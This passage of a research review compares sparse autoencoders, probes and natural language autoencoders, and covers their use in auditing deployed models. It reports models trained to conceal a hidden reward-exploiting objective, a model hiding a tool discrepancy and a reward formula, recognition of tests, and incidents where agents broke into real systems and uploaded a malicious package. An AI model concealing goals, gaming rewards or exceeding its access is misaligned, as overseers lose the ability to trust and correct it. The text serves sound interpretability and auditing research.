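The SAE latents helped the team find faults in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts simply responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the results slightly understate what the SAEs contributed.

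The team decided to put less work into SAEs, partly because of this result. Other groups had also reported failures at probing, steering and removing knowledge, SAEs had known faults such as absorption, and there were few clear successes. The team still considered SAEs useful for investigating unexplained behaviour, and it released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

Samuel Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, objected in the comments that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe here. He argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use, as his team did when it removed gender-related latents from a classifier of professions. But he acknowledged that deleting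 gendered words from the text had since been found to work well on that task too.

### 113 datasets

A result from one task could be an exception, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested 113 tasks. Each was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Two of them also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

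For each task, the team picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. It compared this classifier with five standard methods applied to the original activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

With so many SAEs and settings to try, one of them will beat the baselines on almost any dataset by luck. The team therefore chose the method for each task using only a separate validation set, then applied it to the test set. They measured how much the test result improved when SAE classifiers were among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAEs made the average test result slightly worse.

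The team had expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions:

| Condition | What the team changed | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Unfamiliar texts | Eight datasets with, for example, another language or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

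In some of these settings, the procedure picked SAEs for up to 40 datasets. SAEs could score best on the validation data without doing better on the test data.

A smaller experiment came closer to what Marks had proposed. Kantamneni and colleagues took SAE classifiers that had done badly on unfamiliar texts and had a language model rank their eight latents by how relevant the descriptions seemed. For detecting the phrase "living room", the model ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, so the descriptions helped to improve the classifiers, at least on these two tasks.

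### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering with them. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE latents, which should have favoured the SAEs. Each concept had 72 texts that contained it, written by a language model, and 72 that did not. The test texts included hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

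One of the simplest methods takes the average activation on texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction w. The dot product of w with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w to the activation steers the model towards the concept.

The table shows averages over the four layers. The steering score, which has a maximum of 2, combines the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, as in Wang and colleagues' later study.

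| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
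| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The two SAE rows differ in how the latent was chosen. For the first, Wu and colleagues used a description that a language model had written earlier, while most of the other methods learned from the labelled texts. For the second, they used the labelled texts to choose the latent, and most of the gap in detection disappeared, although the SAE was still hardly better than counting words. So the dictionary often had a suitable latent, but choosing by description missed it.

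Better labels did nothing for steering, however, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE.

Prompting steered the models far better than any other method, but these models had been trained to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs find the model's features. The average-difference direction is a better comparison because it changes the activations in the same way as an SAE latent. It also steered better than the latent.

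### Choosing the output language

The gap between the average difference and an SAE was much larger in *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answer. It consists of 70 English questions and their translations into 31 other languages. The model has to answer in a different language from the one the question is asked in. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for answers in the right language and one for relevance.

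| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| Average difference between activations | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Average difference between SAE latents | 42.3 |

Scores varied widely between some languages. An English instruction scored 83.8 for Swahili and 68.7 for Maltese, while the average difference scored 49.8 and 15.6. Overall, neurons did nearly as well as the average difference, and neither needed a trained dictionary.

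The SAE method and the direct method both used 10 million tokens of text per language. The SAE method averaged the latent values for each language, subtracted one set of averages from the other, added the difference to the current latents and decoded the result. It also added back the reconstruction error, so that error can't explain the low score.

The two methods are closely related mathematically. At the same layer and on the same text, and before any scaling,

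direction from the latents = direct direction − difference in average reconstruction error

If the SAE were perfect, the two directions would be identical. Adding back the current error doesn't restore the part missing from the direction, so the SAE method would perform worse if the errors differed systematically between languages.

But the comparison doesn't establish that this was the cause. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out in their October 2026 survey that SAEs were available for only five layers and that the benchmark's team selected each method's settings separately. The scores come from layer 20 for the direct method and layer 25 for the SAE. The team also scaled the direct method's direction in activation space and the SAE's in latent space, so a strength of 5 may not be an equally large change for both. But an SAE was available for layer 20, so the missing layers are unlikely to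 explain the whole 42.2-point gap.

### Why some studies find an advantage

Some positive results come from choosing better SAE latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced automatic descriptions with the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts. They looked for latents active mainly in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum they studied. They then chose a steering strength for each latent.

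On Gemma 2 9B, latents chosen this way steered much better than in AxBench. For several forums, they scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. Some of the gain probably comes from easier concepts, since prompting also improved with the new labels. The LoRA scores are also for AxBench's concepts, not the new ones. The result covers only the latents that best matched a tag, and the dictionary may have no latent for the concept a user wants. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, and see more use for it in research than in products.

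Classification results depend heavily on pooling, which is how a method combines information from different tokens. If a long prompt mentions a dangerous pathogen once, near the beginning, a latent for pathogens may be active only on that word. Taking the latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt would detect the mention, while a linear probe on the last token works only if the model has carried the information forward to that token.

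An Anthropic study of biology-related misuse found a slight advantage for SAEs when it pooled latents this way. The DeepMind team found little benefit from pooling, perhaps because Gemma's activations at the end of the user's message already combined the evidence of harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried pooling, and the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank once the baseline could combine tokens with a learned attention step.

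Gallifant and colleagues reported better classification with SAEs than with the model's activations, but their baseline used only those from the last token. Both they and Kantamneni and colleagues included pooled latents, so pooling alone can't explain why their results disagree. Kantamneni and colleagues' stronger baseline probably explains part of the disagreement, but the studies also differ in their models, data and ways of choosing latents.

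The studies sometimes have different aims. The language benchmark strengthens information about language, while a method called LangSAE removes it so that a search engine can match a question with documents in other languages. An SAE could be good for one purpose and bad for the other, and neither result would show whether its latents are the ones the model uses.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

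All of these tests start with a known concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are least useful in this case, because someone who already knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe, or put the concept in a prompt. Neither method works without a candidate concept, for example when someone wants to find out which properties of a headline attract readers. An SAE supplies thousands of candidates, and the same SAE can be used for many questions.

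Mistakes also do less harm when latents are used to find hypotheses. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about surprise get more clicks, they can label the headlines for surprise and test the hypothesis without the latent. The latent can miss half of the relevant headlines and still lead them to a true pattern, whereas a detector that missed half of all harmful requests would be of little use.

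The distinction between known and unknown concepts leaves out an important case, in which a concept is known but nobody can collect clean examples of it. For instance, it may be hard to find data that distinguish a model that gives the answer it represents as correct from one that gives the answer it predicts people will consider correct. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in such cases, and only about 35% in finding unexpected problems.

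Methods that use features to discover patterns in a collection of texts should also be compared with simpler baselines. For example, a language model can read the texts and suggest patterns without anyone first training a dictionary of features.

Peng and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which some of the same researchers compared SAEs with such alternatives. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing whole texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and turned the latents' descriptions into hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or counting short phrases, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. A similar method, applied to data on which chatbot answers people prefer, showed that people often chose toxic answers and often rejected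 answers that stressed environmental sustainability.

### Differences between texts and faults in training data

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one SAE to study texts from many sources. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value that each of the SAE's roughly 65,000 latents reached. To compare two collections, they calculated the share of texts in each collection where a latent was active, then looked for the latents whose shares differed most.

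The first test used collections with known differences. A language model compared the top five latents with the known difference, giving a score of 1 for a match and 0.5 for something related. The average score was 0.75 for differences in film genre and 0.8 for differences in tone.

They then compared the answers of different chatbots. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in a question more often than nine other models, by 20 percentage points. When a language model checked the proposed differences, those from the SAE were larger on average than those from two methods that used only language models, and the SAE method cost between half and one-eighth as much. But the check favours the SAE method, which selects latents for large differences in frequency, because the check measures something similar. The language models tended to propose broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning, that may be more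 important even if they are less frequent.

The strongest evidence comes from the training data of Tulu 3, an openly documented language model. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples for pairs of latents that were active together unusually often, one in the prompt and one in the answer. They found that latents for mathematics and lists in the prompt were paired in this way with latents for "hope" in the answer. Many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

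The next step was to check whether Tulu 3 had learned this. It produced the phrase on new mathematics problems, especially those with several parts and a character, and on some programming problems with the same structure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training data.

This is a real discovery, because the researchers confirmed it in the model's behaviour without relying on the SAE. A language model that read the same data had missed it. However, the fault is harmless, and a simple count of repeated phrases might also have revealed it.

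In a related test, Jiang and colleagues planted ten texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

The same latents also worked well for searches where the user names a property but gives no labelled examples. When the query was "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary search returned a text about loops, while the SAE search returned a text that kept repeating itself. Across six collections, SAE searches generally matched or beat the alternatives, and combining them with the strongest alternative worked best. So SAEs can also be useful for known concepts, at least when labels are missing.

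These successes don't show that the latents reveal how the studied models work, because Llama 3.3 only read the texts, most of which other models or people had written. A latent can label a text very well even if the model that wrote the text has no matching feature.

### Proteins and genomes

Biology could provide a more demanding test, because a network trained on proteins or DNA may have learned patterns that biologists don't yet know. Adams and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, trained SAEs on a protein language model, which is a network trained on amino acid sequences. Some of the SAEs' latents predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. Researchers have also applied SAEs to Evo 2, a model of genomes.

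If a latent matches a structure that biologists have already annotated, the match is evidence that the latent is meaningful, but it isn't a new biological finding. If an unexplained latent predicts heat resistance, its role remains a hypothesis until someone alters the protein and measures the result. Peng and colleagues describe the protein findings as hypotheses, and mention neither laboratory tests nor comparisons with a probe trained directly on the protein model's activations.

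## Use on deployed models

Developers of commercial models mostly use decompositions to find out why a model misbehaves. They seldom know the cause in advance, so the work is closer to searching for unknown patterns than to detecting an already labelled concept. For the same reason, they usually have no correct answer to check their findings against.

### A hidden objective with a known answer

An exception is the auditing game that Samuel Marks and other Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. They gave a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and teams tried to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the training. The model first learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during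 training. The biases included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model had a single motive for these behaviors, which was to exploit the errors of reward models.

Three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. SAEs helped because some latents activated on text about reward-model bias and often also at the marker that opens the model's turn.

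A later experiment raised doubts about what the SAE had contributed. Anthropic researchers gave the task to AI agents, which could succeed with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. Such a search would help little if the data behind a real problem were very rare, or if no particular documents had caused it.

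### Persona features

A model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, OpenAI researchers looked for the cause in GPT-4o by comparing the values of SAE latents before and after such training. Of the latents that had become more active, the most important responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Strengthening it made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it made the retrained models less harmful. The researchers propose that bad examples in one area strengthen a character the model can already imitate, and that this character behaves badly in other areas too.

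Other researchers partly reproduced the result in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found latents for villains and for gaslighting that became more active after the harmful training.

These interventions show that the latent can produce and reduce the behaviour. A simpler direction, such as the average difference between the activations of the retrained and original models, might have steered the model just as well, but it would have come without the texts that suggested what the latent represents. The explanation depends on those texts, because the interventions alone only show how to control the behaviour.

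### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Developers test how a model behaves in invented scenarios, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Good behaviour in such a test is less reassuring if the model recognises that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but was also much better than earlier models at recognising them.

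Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and subtracted its activations on prompts such as "you are talking to a real user". They then suppressed the resulting direction while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from treating the scenarios as tests, so they could measure its behaviour again. In Nanda's account, the direction that worked came from a pair of prompts rather than from a dictionary.

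Anthropic suppressed similar directions in Claude Opus 4.6 during nine tests of misalignment. In six of them, the model showed almost no sign of recognising the test even without suppression. In the other three, stronger suppression made the model mention less often that it suspected a test.

If harmful behaviour becomes more common after such an edit, the model's earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But the edit might also have weakened something else, such as the model's caution. Edits of the same size in random directions are therefore an important control, as they are for single latents.

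### System cards and incident reports

Anthropic also used an SAE to examine Claude Mythos Preview for the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the methods, the SAE covered a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers used gradients to estimate which latents affected the output, much as Marks and colleagues did in their circuits. The latents had labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

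Labels like these are easy to overinterpret. A latent may be labeled "guilt and shame" because it is active on stories about guilty people. If it is also active when the model deletes a file without permission, the model may represent the deletion as wrong, or the situation may only resemble those stories. Latents with similar labels can also have different effects, as the desperation latents in Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

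Incidents in 2026 were a harder test of these methods. During cybersecurity exercises, four Claude models broke into real systems because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Investigators wanted to know whether the model had represented its surroundings as real despite what it wrote.

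Anthropic reports that analyses of the activations "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state or overstated its confidence. They also weakly suggested that a second model had rationalised the evidence so that it could continue its task. Most of the stronger evidence came from behaviour. When investigators edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw each tool output in isolation were also much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

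Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later said that it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the models had written. Its pre-release audits had also failed to warn of misalignment this severe. Published successes don't show how many problems the same audits missed, and this miss was discovered only because something went wrong.

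### Descriptions in place of latents

An SAE can express an activation only in terms of the latents it has, and someone then has to work out what each latent means. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which replaces the list of latents with a few paragraphs of text:

activation h → verbaliser → text → reconstructor → reconstruction ĥ

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the language model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's vector, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads this description, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into ĥ.

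Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², as in an SAE, and the limit on the text's length serves roughly the same purpose as an SAE's sparsity penalty. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because it chooses discrete words and gradients can't pass through that choice. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to a smaller error.

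This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the verbaliser drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given a passage and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. During the later reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

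To check whether the two parts shared a private code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the verbaliser was first trained on another model's guesses, so its descriptions would probably sound plausible even where they were wrong, which makes plausibility poor evidence of accuracy.

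### What the descriptions found in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, and before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

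This led the team to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found such data. It is good evidence for the explanation because it doesn't depend on the NLA, but only training a model without that data could show that it was the cause.

In a second case, the team gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions, which came from a quicker method than decomposition, suggested that the model had already worked out the answer before it called the tool. The team used the decomposition to check this hypothesis, and an attribution graph supported it. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than a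 latent for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output.

The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of the arithmetic better than it supports this conclusion.

The team could also intervene by editing a description. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after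 a random edit.

Since the edit didn't involve odd numbers, it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than just promoting certain answers. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it in the public version of the model. In a similar experiment, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded about half the time.

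### Text that goes beyond the activation

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the descriptions' claims about the passage the model had been reading and check them against the passage. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

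False details can survive training because the reconstructor only has to produce an activation close to the original, and the name of the wrong Korean chronicle may get it almost as close as the right one. Consistent with this, when the team deleted single claims, deleting true ones harmed the reconstruction most on average, followed by false but related ones, then unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to tell which claims in a given description were true.

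Readers can check a claim about the passage against the text, but they have no such check for a claim about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is a language model, so it may draw conclusions that the original model did not. For example, if an activation represents an engineer, an affair and a threatened shutdown, the verbaliser might infer that the scene comes from a safety test even if the original model did not. An SAE latent is just one weighted sum with a threshold, so it can add much less information of its own.

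Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the verbaliser receives only one activation, so it has less information to draw conclusions from than a model that answers questions about the whole conversation. They also prefer it to activation oracles, models trained to answer researchers' questions about an activation, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" already suggests an answer. The oracles they trained also gave confident wrong answers, and rewording a question could change their scores by ten percentage points.

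### Measuring unspoken suspicion

The possibility of added inferences matters most when NLAs are used to detect whether a model has recognised a test without saying so, which is their best-known use. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and mentioned no suspicion, but one description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

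To measure awareness of being tested more widely, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a language model to grade the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response. A response counted as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. The paper reports awareness on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In the destructive-action runs, the model itself never mentioned a test.

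These percentages depend heavily on the rule that a response is flagged if at least one of its 50 descriptions is. If the grader flagged 0.6% of descriptions independently, it would flag 26% of responses. The researchers therefore use the measure only for comparisons, and don't treat it as the probability that the model considers a situation a test.

The researchers checked the measure in three ways. First, it was higher on most tests than in real use. Second, it fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts of 11 tests more realistic, for example by turning an exam question into a chemist's request for help, although several of these differences could be noise. Third, it rose when they added a direction for being tested to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. The third check is weaker because the edit changes the same activations that the verbaliser reads. It shows that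 the verbaliser can detect the direction, but not that the direction represents what the model believes.

The measure can also miss suspicion that the model expresses openly. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote that it might be in a test. This is partly because tokens are sampled at random, and the remark takes up only a few of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention a test. The method may also miss unstated suspicion, and then nothing in the text would reveal the error.

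### The audit benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the auditing game again to test whether NLAs help to find a hidden objective. The auditor was now an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the model and use tools. They trained the NLA and a new SAE on general text without the invented Oxford documents.

Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting reward models. Some NLA descriptions identified the habits as known reward-model biases, and some named the Oxford study.

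This is a clear advantage over the SAE, but the NLA started with more information. Unlike the SAE, it began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. This is a strength of the method, since an auditor could do the same with any model, but it means the result is not simply a comparison of text with latents.

The researchers also knew which layer to read. They chose one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the motive. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have chosen the wrong layer. The team had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

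When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, they found the documents almost at once and the NLA didn't help. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents discovered. It was mainly useful for connecting a habit with the motive behind it.

The compute that NLAs require limits how widely they can be used. Training one for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, not counting the preliminary training on summaries. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation requires generating roughly five million tokens, and audits often involve longer conversations. Running an SAE or a linear probe on every token would take much less compute.

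### Why the laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of strategy in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues. The team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that it considers critical to making artificial general intelligence go well and that interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage in solving. It measures progress by results on practical tasks.

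Nanda attributes the change partly to the team's experience with SAEs. In early 2024, the team improved measures such as reconstruction but learned little about whether the method was useful. It learned more from proxy tasks, which researchers can test now and which resemble problems they expect later. On these tasks, SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but, as in the test on harmful requests, did worse than simpler tools when the concept was already known. The Sonnet 4.5 case also influenced the change, because a very simple method had solved an important problem without near-complete understanding of the model.

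Nanda proposes keeping research driven by curiosity but limiting it to about two weeks at a time, then looking for an objective task that can show whether the finding is true and useful. Nanda also sees a place for deep investigation when a model does something suspicious, because a developer would need a rigorous account of what happened before acting on it.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim used to be to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

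One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the growing need to investigate incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Such investigations often depend on what the model represented when it acted.

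These reasons are more about urgency than about whether any theory of features is true. A team could believe that a full decomposition is possible and still decide that it would come too late.

### The case for continuing

Work on decomposition continued after both announcements. In June 2026, Anthropic published preliminary work on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation, and the calculator case shows how attribution graphs can test an idea that came from an NLA. Anthropic is also improving tools that need no dictionary. In October, it introduced a version of the J-lens that groups similar activations and calculates a separate table of slopes for each group. This version reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

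Cammarata makes the most direct case for continuing to reverse-engineer whole networks. If most neurons already have understandable roles, researchers can study them directly and use AI agents to run experiments at scale. Cammarata attributes the slow progress of recent years to the belief that networks were tangled, and considers the original aim still realistic. The argument depends on disputed evidence about neurons' roles.

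A more limited argument for studying a model's internal mechanisms doesn't depend on understanding the whole network. An NLA describes what one activation contains, but not how the model computed it or which later steps use it. Some information may also be impossible for a model to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though researchers can find it by examining the model's internal mechanisms.
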